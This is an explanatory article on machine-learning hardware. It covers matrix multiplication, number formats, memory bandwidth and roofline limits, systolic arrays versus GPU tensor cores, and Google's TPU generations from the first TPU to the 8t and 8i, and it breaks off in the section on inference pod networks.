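# Specialised machine-learning chips from Google, Apple and Tesla, and the GPUs most practitioners use

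## How chips run machine learning

A machine-learning accelerator is a chip, or a block within a chip, that does the arithmetic of machine learning much faster than an ordinary processor. Google, Apple and Tesla have each designed such hardware, mainly for their own products and data centres. Most people who build machine-learning models use graphics processing units (GPUs), parallel processors that were first made for drawing images and now run general calculations. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the GPU market. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite estimates that GPUs of all makes bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, and that Nvidia alone will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. Governments restrict the export of some of these chips. Whether a rule covers a given chip depends on a few technical measures,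 which are calculated the same way for a Google chip and a gaming card.

### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Data enters the network as numbers too, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. Engineers arrange the weights in one grid, or matrix, and the data in another, so that a layer's main job becomes a single matrix multiplication. To get one entry of the answer, go along a row of the first matrix and down a column of the second, multiply the numbers in pairs, and add:

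```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 1×5 + 2×7   1×6 + 2×8 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 3×5 + 4×7   3×6 + 4×8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, or 12 operations. No entry of the answer depends on any other, so a chip with enough circuits can compute all four at once, which is why parallel processors suit the work. When the first matrix has B rows and D columns and the second has D rows and F columns, the exact count is B × F × (2D − 1) operations. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 handbook *How To Scale Your Model*, rounds this to 2 × B × D × F. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations, but the matrices contain only two million numbers, so each number is used in a thousand multiplications. Chip designers exploit this reuse; Google, for example, uses a systolic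 array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours.

Chips do this arithmetic for both training and inference. In training, software runs examples through the network and measures the error in its output. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process, often for weeks. Inference means running the network with the finished weights, as when a chatbot answers a question.

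Machine-learning computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in late 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Patel and Singh. A single H100 at full speed would need about ten years to do this. Patel and Singh estimate 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a later model from Meta, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. One H100 at full speed would need about 200 years.

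### Number formats

A speed in FLOP/s is meaningful only if the number format is known. A computer can store a number in 32 bits (four bytes), 16 bits, 8 bits or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes a number less precise, but it takes up less memory, moves faster and needs smaller circuits. For a model with 70 billion weights and one H100, the choice of format has the following effects.

| Format | Bytes per number | Memory for the weights | H100 speed, trillion operations per second |
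|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB | 67 |
| 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB | 989 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 70 GB | 1,979 |
| 4-bit | ½ | 35 GB | no 4-bit matrix circuits |

The jump between 32 and 16 bits is large partly because the 67 is the speed of the GPU's general-purpose circuits, while the lower rows give the speed of its tensor cores, which do only matrix multiplication.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice the figure in the table. According to the Tübingen ML Cloud, a German university's computing service, the higher figure assumes sparsity, meaning that half the numbers, in a regular pattern, are zeros that the chip can skip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a page from a semiconductor research firm, gives the speed without sparsity as 1,979 trillion. The H100's speed can therefore be correctly given as 67, 989, 1,979 or 3,958 trillion operations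 per second, depending on the number format and whether sparsity is assumed. The range is wider on newer hardware. Nvidia rates its GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked GPUs, at 2.88 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and up to 1,440 quadrillion on 4-bit ones, a factor of 500.

Using less precise numbers usually does not ruin a model. Methods such as GPTQ compress each weight of a finished model to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, according to Patel and Singh. The numbers that flow between the layers are harder to compress, because in models above roughly 6.7 billion weights a few of them are about a hundred times larger than the rest. Developers of the leading open models now release 4-bit weights with accuracy indistinguishable from that of 8-bit versions, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*. The B200, successor to the H100, has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic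 and does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 4,500 trillion at 8 bits.

### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Its memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can read or write per second, which is 3.35 trillion bytes (3.35 TB/s) for the H100. The arithmetic in a calculation takes at least the number of operations divided by the chip's arithmetic speed, and moving the data takes at least the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. The chip can do both at once, so the calculation takes at least as long as the slower of the two. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 can do nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, so a calculation that does fewer than that per byte leaves the arithmetic circuits idle for part of the time.

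In 8-bit form, the 70-billion-weight model fills 70 GB of the 80 GB of memory on one H100. To write one token for one user, the chip must read every weight, which takes 21 milliseconds. It then does one multiplication and one addition per weight, 140 billion operations in total, which takes 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Even if they were faster, the time needed to read the weights would limit the model to 48 tokens per second for that user.

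The remedy is to use each weight for many tokens once it has arrived. How To Scale Your Model estimates that an H100 must process about 300 tokens together before the computation takes as long as loading the weights. The chip can process many tokens together when it reads a prompt, since they are all there from the start, and it usually can in training too. It has to write an answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Operators can pool the requests of many users, but Patel and Singh point out that this helps only partly. For every conversation the chip also keeps a store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, and must reread it at each step. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the cache takes 1.3 GB after 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB after 128,000, so a long conversation would no longer fit beside the weights on the H100 in the example.

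Fetching data from memory outside the chip also uses far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation.

Over the long run, arithmetic speed has grown much faster than bandwidth. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, found that over 20 years the peak speed of server chips grew 3.0-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. That compounds to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links. The ratio of bandwidth to speed has kept falling in recent generations, according to *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference. Nvidia's latest step, from the H100 to the B200, is an exception, with 16-bit speed rising 2.3-fold and memory bandwidth 2.4-fold. *What is your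 GPU*, a guide from the Belgian research institute imec, puts the B200's ratio at about 280 operations per byte, slightly below the H100's.

### Models too large for one chip

GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB in 16-bit form, enough to need five H100s, and the training times above also rule out using a single chip. Developers therefore split such models across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results. The links between chips are slower than each chip's own memory. An H100 sends data to neighbouring chips at 450 GB/s, about a seventh of its memory bandwidth.

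How To Scale Your Model works through the simplest case, in which two chips split a matrix multiplication along the shared dimension D, the number of columns in the first matrix. Each chip computes half of every sum, then the chips exchange their partial sums and add them. Increasing D adds arithmetic without adding data to send. With chips that do 197 trillion FLOP/s and a link of 45 GB/s, D must exceed 8,755 before the arithmetic takes longer than the sending. Below that size, faster chips would not speed up the multiplication without a faster link. Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinet reduces this bottleneck with 130 TB/s of total link bandwidth, though that is still less than a quarter of its total memory bandwidth.

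### From video cards to AlexNet

Nvidia and its rivals developed GPUs for video games, which perform the same simple calculation on millions of pixels at once. *Literature Review and Implementation Overview* (George, 2020) dates the first GPU clusters for scientific calculation to the early 2000s. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) explains that until 2007, programmers had to recast every problem as a set of graphical operations. Several groups built small neural networks that way from 2005, with modest gains in speed. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming platform with a language close to C, which let programmers use GPUs without this step.

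Cireşan and colleagues trained plain networks of up to 12 million weights to recognise handwritten digits. They used a desktop computer with one GTX 280 video card, which ran the training arithmetic 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. Training their best network took nearly five days; at the main processor's speed it would have taken about six months. The network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, fewer than any previously published method. The researchers concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

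Two years later, a similar approach worked on a much harder task. A network now known as AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, described the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained its 60 million weights in five to six days on two GTX 580s, consumer GPUs for personal computers with 3 GB of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so they put half of it on each and let the two exchange data only at certain layers. This larger network had a lower error rate than a version half the size on a single card. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were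 willing to spend on training.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) traces GPU training of image networks back to at least 2006 and places the field's turn to deep learning between 2009 and 2012. Popular histories sometimes start later, with AlexNet, which won a public contest by a wide margin in 2012 using GPUs sold in ordinary computer shops.

### The H100-equivalent

Firms now own millions of chips of dozens of types, and analysts want a single unit for adding them up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's highest speed at 8 bits divided by that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.3, and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese firm Cambricon, counts as 0.26.

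H100 equivalents compare only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so the two count as about equal, although the H200 can hold a much larger model. The comparison also depends on the number format. Epoch AI cites a report of 345 trillion FLOP/s for the Siyuan 590 at 16 bits, which would make it 0.35 of an H100 rather than 0.26. For some Chinese chips, even the basic speed is uncertain. Published 16-bit figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s.

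Software and memory can reverse a ranking of chips by peak speed. Google's TPU v6e (a Tensor Processing Unit) has 92% of the H100's peak speed at 16 bits. *How To Scale Your Model*, written by Google engineers, estimates that H100s usually reach 80–85% of their peak in practice and TPUs closer to 95%, which would put the Google chip slightly ahead. But the TPU v6e has less than half the H100's memory bandwidth, so the H100 could be about twice as fast at generating text, which is limited by bandwidth. Bandwidth figures can mislead too. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of a chip from the start-up Groq, whose bandwidth is usually counted as zero because it has no separate memory module, although its on-chip memory supplies data at 150 TB/s.

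Epoch AI acknowledges these weaknesses and considers the unit most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

### Designers and factories

Nvidia designs the H100, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures it. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, the American firm Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and places the orders, and TSMC fabricates the chips. Cambricon designs its chips and leaves production to SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer. Huawei designs the Ascend line but imported the central piece of silicon from TSMC until the United States tightened its export controls. Those controls can therefore affect a firm that designs its own chips by restricting what its manufacturer can supply.

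## What makes a chip specialised

A chip is more specialised when a larger proportion of its area or energy goes to one kind of calculation and when it can do a narrower range of calculations. TSMC manufactures both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's H100, but people usually call TPUs specialised and the H100 general-purpose because of their designs. The difference is a matter of degree.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, can run a very wide range of programs but spends only a small share of its energy on arithmetic. It runs a program by fetching simple instructions one after another, interpreting each one and carrying it out. According to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article in Communications of the ACM, fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition. In a small embedded processor that MIT (2023) uses as a teaching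 example, arithmetic took 6% of the energy, supplying instructions 42%, supplying data 28%, and the clock and control circuits 24%.

A designer who knows in advance which calculation a chip must do can remove much of this overhead. One instruction can start thousands of multiplications, and the circuits can use shorter numbers. Jouppi, Young and colleagues at Google (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit decimal numbers. Dally (2020), in *Domain-Specific Accelerators*, puts the total gain over a CPU at 10-fold to 10,000-fold, depending on the task.

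### Multiplying matrices in a systolic array

H. T. Kung, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the systolic array in *Why Systolic Architectures?* (1982). The name compares the computer's memory to a heart that pumps data through a network of simple cells. Kung started from the limits of memory bandwidth. If a machine receives 10 million bytes per second and every operation needs two new bytes, it cannot exceed 5 million operations per second, however fast its circuits are. If each number instead passes through six cells in a row, and every cell uses it in an operation, the limit rises to 30 million with the same memory.

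This helps only when a calculation has more operations than inputs and outputs, as matrix multiplication does. It does not help with adding two matrices, because each number is used in only one addition.

The two small matrices from the previous section show the steps. Let 1, 2, 3 and 4 be the data and 5, 6, 7 and 8 the weights. The array has four cells, and each cell holds one weight throughout, as in Google's design:

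```
data in              column 1    column 2
1, then 3  →  row 1      5           6
2, then 4  →  row 2      7           8
                         ↓           ↓
                         finished sums
```

At every step, each cell multiplies the data number arriving from its left by its own weight and adds any sum arriving from above. It then passes the new sum down and the data number to the right. The second row starts one step late so that its data numbers arrive at the same time as the matching sums from the first row.

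| Step | Cell with 5 | Cell with 6 | Cell with 7 | Cell with 8 | Finished sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle | none |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | idle | 19 |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 | 43 and 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = 50 | 50 |

The memory supplies each data number once, and the array uses it twice. An array 256 cells wide would use each data number in 256 multiplications. The cells in the example are idle half the time because the array has to fill and drain, but they are idle for a smaller share of the time with more data. With 1,000 rows of data, the same array would take 1,002 steps and each cell would work in 1,000 of them.

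### Multiplying the same matrices on a GPU

A GPU divides work among threads, short sequences of instructions that run side by side. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU, was the company's first with tensor cores. Nvidia's 2017 white paper *The World's Most Advanced Data Center GPU* describes its design. The chip has 80 processing blocks, each with its own arithmetic circuits, registers (small, very fast stores for numbers in use) and cache (a larger store for recently used data). A block can keep up to 2,048 threads in progress, in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp carry out the same instruction on different numbers, so the block fetches that instruction once for all 32.

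To multiply the 2-by-2 matrices on the ordinary circuits, a program can give each of the four entries of the answer to its own thread:

1. Each thread works out where its row and column are in memory and loads them into registers. The thread for the top-left entry loads 1, 2, 5 and 7. The four threads load 16 numbers in total, although the matrices contain only eight, and the cache can supply the repeats.
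2. Each thread multiplies its first pair of numbers. The top-left thread gets 1 × 5 = 5.
3. Each thread multiplies its second pair and adds the earlier result. The top-left thread gets 2 × 7 + 5 = 19.
4. Each thread writes its entry to memory.

While one warp waits for data, the block can work on another. A GPU therefore does a lot of work per second if the program has enough threads, but each result may take a while to arrive.

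A tensor core replaces the second and third steps. In one clock cycle, it multiplies two 4-by-4 blocks of numbers and adds a third block to the result, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The 2-by-2 matrices, padded with zeros, would need only eight of those multiplications. For larger matrices, NVIDIA's *Volta Architecture* (2018) shows the 32 threads of a warp working together on 16-by-16 blocks, each of which takes 64 tensor-core operations.

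The V100 has 640 tensor cores, each of which does 128 operations per cycle at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second. This gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, eight times the 15.7 trillion that the ordinary circuits reach on 32-bit numbers. In practice the gain is smaller. In a study listed by SeRC, a Swedish research centre for scientific computing, researchers got at most 83 trillion from a V100.

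A tensor core multiplies two 4-by-4 blocks of numbers and uses each number four times. A 256-by-256 systolic array uses each data number 256 times, so it needs less energy to move data. Small tensor cores, however, waste less capacity on matrices of awkward sizes. A 600-by-600 matrix divides exactly into 4-by-4 blocks, but it fills only 61% of the nine 256-by-256 blocks needed to cover it.

### Google's first TPU

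Google's engineers had discussed special chips for the company's data centres since 2006 but, according to Jouppi and colleagues, decided against them because the few programs that would benefit could run almost free on spare capacity. In 2013 they estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would force Google to double its data centres. The company urgently began building an inference chip with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU, and kept buying GPUs for training. The team first tried FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can rewire after manufacture, but found they could not match the GPUs of the time. It then designed its own chip, which was running in data centres within 15 months, in 2015.

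The centre of the chip is a systolic array of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell does one 8-bit multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 700 MHz, or 700 million cycles per second. The peak speed follows:

```
256 × 256 cells                     = 65,536 cells
65,536 cells × 2 operations         = 131,072 operations per cycle
131,072 × 700 million cycles/second ≈ 92 trillion operations per second
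```

To run a layer of a network, the TPU copies data from the server into a 24 MiB buffer on the chip (one MiB is about a million bytes) and reads weights from a separate 8 GiB memory. The array multiplies the two, another circuit applies the layer's simple non-linear function, and the results go back to the buffer for the next layer. The server sends the TPU all its instructions, of which there are about a dozen kinds. Because a single multiplication instruction can keep the array busy for thousands of cycles, the chip does little work reading instructions.

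The array takes up about a quarter of the TPU and the buffer almost a third. Control circuits take up 2%, and Jouppi and colleagues note that they need much more space on a CPU or GPU. The TPU also lacks caches, multithreading and the circuits that CPUs use to guess which instructions will come next. These features raise a processor's average speed but make the time for any one calculation harder to predict. The TPU's specialisation also limits what it can do. It runs at a quarter of its full speed when both weights and data have 16 bits, and it cannot multiply matrices in floating-point arithmetic, which almost all training used at the time.

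### The roofline model

The peak speed of 92 trillion holds only when weights reach the array fast enough. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, expressed this limit in a formula:

```
attainable speed = the lesser of:
    peak speed
    memory bandwidth × operations per byte read from memory
```

The limit that left an H100 idle in the previous section can be shown on a graph of attainable speed against operations per byte. Speed rises steadily until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner is called the ridge point. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of calculations to its left, while the chip's peak arithmetic speed limits those to its right.

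The first TPU could perform 92 trillion operations per second but read weights at only 34 GB/s, so it needed about 2,700 operations per byte of weights to reach full speed. Jouppi and colleagues give this ridge point as 1,350 because they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Either way, the chip had to use each weight more than a thousand times after loading it to reach full speed.

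Networks differ in how much they reuse each weight. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), where every number in one layer feeds every number in the next, each weight is used in one multiply-add per example. If the TPU processes 200 examples together, it does 200 multiply-adds, or 400 operations, for each one-byte weight. At 34 billion weights per second, that limits it to 13.6 trillion operations per second. A convolutional network (CNN), the usual type for images at the time, reuses weights much more because it applies the same ones at many positions in a picture. The third type in Google's tests was the LSTM, a network for sequences such as speech and text.

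Jouppi and colleagues measured two networks of each type, which together represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres. They included a ranking system for web search, a network from Google's translation service and one from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The table below applies the roofline formula to their figures.

| Network | Share of TPUs in use, July 2016 | Multiply-adds per weight byte | Roofline limit, trillion operations per second | Measured speed |
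|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% (both MLPs) | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 29% (both LSTMs) | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 5% (both CNNs) | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

The formula accounts well for four of the six networks. The MLPs and LSTMs, which made up 90% of the work, could not have exceeded 15% of peak speed however well Google's programmers tuned them. CNN0, which had plenty of reuse, ran at 93% of peak.

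The formula leaves out some of what limits the other two networks. LSTM1 uses the 600-by-600 matrix mentioned above, which leaves many cells of the array without useful weights. CNN1 averages 1,750 multiply-adds per byte, but four of its layers do only 32, and the chip spent about 35% of its time loading their weights. In CNN1's other layers, many cells again had no useful weights. A roofline is an upper bound, and using a single average for each network can set that bound too high.

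The formula also predicts which improvements help. In simulations, four times the bandwidth made the chip three times as fast on average, while a faster clock alone did almost nothing. Enlarging the array to 512 by 512 made the chip slightly slower. The engineers also simulated a version with the type of memory in Nvidia's K80 GPU, which would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold for about 10 extra watts. This version was 3.2 times as fast on Google's mix of work, after allowing for time spent exchanging data with the server.

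### Results against a CPU and a GPU

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two products in Google's data centres in 2015, an 18-core Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80. Weighted by Google's mix of work, one TPU was 29 times as fast as one Intel chip and 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two chips. The TPU's lead over the Intel chip ranged from 71-fold on the CNN1 workload to 1.2-fold on LSTM1, where the K80 matched the TPU. On MLP0, the TPU ran at 13% of its peak speed but still did more than four times as many operations per second as the K80 could at its peak.

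Response time explains part of the gap. Many of these networks served people waiting for an answer, and the developers of MLP0 required 99% of requests to finish within 7 milliseconds. Processing many requests together raises a chip's output but makes each request wait longer. Under the time limit, the K80 reached 37% of its highest output on MLP0, the CPU 42% and the TPU 80%. The TPU came closer to its highest output because it could finish a batch of 200 in time.

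Several of the comparisons were weak, some by the engineers' own account:

- The CPU did its arithmetic in floating point, although it could also use 8-bit numbers. On the one network for which Google had 8-bit code for the CPU, that code ran about 3.5 times as fast. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a similar gain on all six would cut the TPU's lead in performance per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.
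- That lead of 41–83 times leaves out the power used by the server that hosts the TPU. Counting the whole server, the lead was 17–34 times over the CPU and 14–16 times over the K80.
- The K80 was an old design with no 8-bit arithmetic. In The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, an article from April 2017, the Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said that the company had designed that generation in 2009 for scientific computing, before research on deep learning with GPUs had begun.
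- Google ran the K80 with its faster clock setting off, because the extra heat would have forced it to put fewer cards in each server. This mattered less. On LSTM1 the setting raised speed 1.4-fold and power use 1.3-fold.
- Google did not publish what it paid for any of the chips, so performance per watt had to stand in for performance per dollar.

In reply, Nvidia claimed that its P40, a GPU released in 2016, ran an image network twice as fast as the TPU, with responses in under 10 milliseconds. The Next Platform put this at 560,000 results per second against 280,000. But Jouppi and colleagues measured the 280,000 on MLP0, a different kind of network, so the two figures are not comparable. On paper, the P40 does up to 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak, and has a power limit of 250 watts to the TPU's 75.

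The 2017 results are good evidence that the TPU was a better choice for Google's inference work in 2015 than the alternatives Google tested. They are weaker evidence of how much specialised chips gain over general-purpose ones, because some of the TPU's lead came from 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia had added to its GPUs by the time the paper appeared.

### Hard cases

The V100 is hard to classify because it has both specialised and general-purpose hardware. In its white paper, Nvidia describes the design as "highly specialized for running deep learning workloads", and the tensor cores supply most of the chip's peak speed. According to Nvidia, however, they add "only modest area and power costs". The chip also has 320 units for handling images and 2,560 circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need and neural networks do not. It can therefore run a wide range of programs,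 but only those with large matrix multiplications can reach 125 trillion FLOP/s. Others get an eighth of that or less. The V100 is best described as a general-purpose chip with specialised parts. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, argues that GPUs are an ideal base for such parts because every kind of accelerator needs the fast memory and communication that a GPU already has.

The same description fits a GPU with a matrix unit in each core, as in Apple's recent chips. Each core can still run its other instructions, and software that doesn't use the matrix unit works as before. Without its matrix units, such a GPU would be slower at machine learning but otherwise unchanged, whereas the first TPU could do almost nothing without its matrix hardware.

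A TPU can run many different programs, but it is still specialised because those programs consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Developers wrote six of its networks in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, using 100 to 1,500 lines of code each. The same chip ranked search results, translated text and played Go, and Google's later TPUs can also train networks. *Architecture of the PSC* describes an earlier programmable systolic chip, from the early 1980s, with its own instruction memory and a general arithmetic unit beside its multiplier. That chip could do a wider range of work than a fixed array, but it used more of its area for things other than multiplication.

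A chip with one model fixed in its circuits would be more specialised than any of these. It would not have to load weights from memory, which was the bottleneck for the MLPs and LSTMs on the first TPU, but its owner could not replace the model. Size would also be a problem, since the first TPU had only 28 MiB of memory on the chip, and a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 GB even at 4 bits per weight. Such a chip would pay off only if its model stayed in use long enough to cover the cost of designing and making it. The first TPU avoided this risk because its networks were software. Google's engineers wanted it to be flexible enough for networks later than those of 2013, and they reported that it still suited the networks of 2017.

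### What the distinction still tells us

Peak speed does not show whether a chip is specialised. The V100 and the first TPU have similar peaks, at 125 trillion 16-bit and 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Share and range are better predictors of who will find a chip worth having. Kung observed that manufacturers seldom make special-purpose machines in large numbers, so the machines have to be cheap to design. Google could justify the design cost because it had an enormous amount of one kind of work. Buck argued against custom AI chips for everyone else, saying that building one is "an incredibly expensive and challenging task" while Nvidia brings out a new design almost every year. A research group that may switch to a new type of network next month has no steady load like Google's, so range matters more to it than share.

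## Google's Tensor Processing Units

Google has designed eight generations of TPU, and only the first was limited to inference. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a Google talk at a chip designers' conference, describes the second TPU as designed for training, with memory that the chips share. Google then roughly alternated between chips that favour training and chips that favour inference.

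The first TPU lacked the hardware needed for training. A training run makes millions of tiny adjustments to the weights, and 8-bit integers are too coarse to record them, so later TPUs also multiply matrices in 16-bit floating point. Large training runs need thousands of chips, so Google began designing the network that connects them along with the chip itself.

The table shows four recent TPU generations. Google builds TPUs in pods, which are large groups of linked chips. All speeds are for 16-bit numbers. An exaFLOP/s is a million trillion operations per second.

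| TPU | Year | Speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Chips per pod | Speed per pod, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 2022 | 275 | 1.2 | 4,096 | 1.1 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2.8 | 8,960 | 4.1 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 918 | 1.6 | 256 | 0.2 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 2,307 | 7.4 | 9,216 | 21.3 |

The figures for v5p and later come from Google Cloud's documentation page *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and those for v4 from Wccftech (2025), which reported on an earlier Google talk. Wccftech also repeats Google's claim that an Ironwood chip is more than 16 times as fast as a v4. That is the gain at 8 bits, and at 16 bits Ironwood is 8.4 times as fast. Google's introduction to the chip, *Ironwood*, notes that the v4 and v5p only emulate 8-bit arithmetic, so they run no faster at 8 bits than at 16, whereas Ironwood runs twice as fast.

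Google's 2015 TPU did only inference. According to DCD (2025), Google nevertheless presented Ironwood as its first TPU designed specifically for inference, though its documentation describes Ironwood as a chip for both training and inference.

### Pods and optical switches

The chips in a pod exchange data over a dedicated network, which is much faster than the one connecting the rest of the data centre. A customer can rent a whole pod or part of one, which Google calls a slice, and software can use the slice as if it were one machine.

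Pod size matters because chips exchange data much faster within a pod than between pods. An Ironwood chip can exchange 1,200 GB/s with other chips in its pod, counting both directions, but only 12.5 GB/s over the data-centre network. As the two-chip example showed, splitting a model across chips speeds up the work only while the arithmetic takes longer than sending the data. Two halves of a model in the same pod can therefore exchange about a hundred times as much data as two halves in different pods before communication limits their speed.

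Each Ironwood chip has six links, one to each neighbour in a three-dimensional grid. The grid wraps around, so the last chip in each row connects to the first, forming a 3D torus. The basic block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, and 144 of these cubes make up a full pod.

Optical switches join the cubes by directing light from one fibre to another, so Google can change which cubes are neighbours without moving any cables. According to Lockwood's notes on the TPU v4, that generation needed ten seconds to rearrange its cubes. The shape of the arrangement affects how many chips a message may have to pass through. In a ring of eight chips, the farthest chip is four steps away, since a message can go round either way. If a customer rents 512 chips as an 8 × 8 × 8 block, the longest path is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 steps, compared with 2 + 2 + 16 = 20 if the chips are arranged as 4 × 4 × 32.

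The switches also help training recover when a chip fails. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, told reporters that "if any one chip fails, computation stops", according to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*. The switches then replace the failed chip with a spare, and the software resumes from the last saved copy of the model. Google aims for its newest training pods to spend over 97% of their time on useful work. At 97%, a 30-day training run would still lose about 22 hours.

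### The 8t and the 8i

In April 2026 Google announced an eighth generation with two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. One reason for the split is that circuits a task doesn't use still take up area and some of the power budget. The table combines Google Cloud's documentation for Ironwood with figures from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a technical description by two Google employees. The pod speeds for the 8t and 8i are the chip speeds multiplied by the number of chips in a pod.

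| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | training and inference | large-scale training | inference |
| Peak speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 4,614 (8-bit) | 12,600 (4-bit) | 10,100 (4-bit) |
| Memory per chip | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |
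| Peak speed per pod, exaFLOP/s | 42.5 (8-bit) | 121 (4-bit) | 11.6 (4-bit) |
| Network | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |

The 8t does arithmetic faster than the 8i but has less memory, and its memory bandwidth is about 12% below Ironwood's. Google doubled the bandwidth between chips, which TechTarget mistakenly reported as a doubling of memory bandwidth.

By the roofline formula, the 8t must do about 1,900 operations on every byte it reads to reach its 4-bit peak, and the 8i about 1,200. Writing an answer for a single user takes far fewer operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. With the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples in 4-bit form, the limit for one user would be 187 tokens per second on the 8t, 211 on Ironwood and 246 on the 8i, making the 8t the slowest of the three at this task despite its having the highest peak speed.

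The 8i's larger on-chip memory is meant to hold the key-value cache. Vahdat writes in Google's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, that the aim is to keep "a model's active working set entirely on-chip". For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the cache would need the on-chip memory of four 8i chips after 4,000 tokens and of 112 chips, about a tenth of a pod, after 128,000.

### Shorter paths between inference chips

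The network of the 8i pod differs from the torus because many current models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so any chip may need to send data to any other at any moment. On a torus that can mean a long trip. Gupta and Mugazambi work out the longest path for 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 block:

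```
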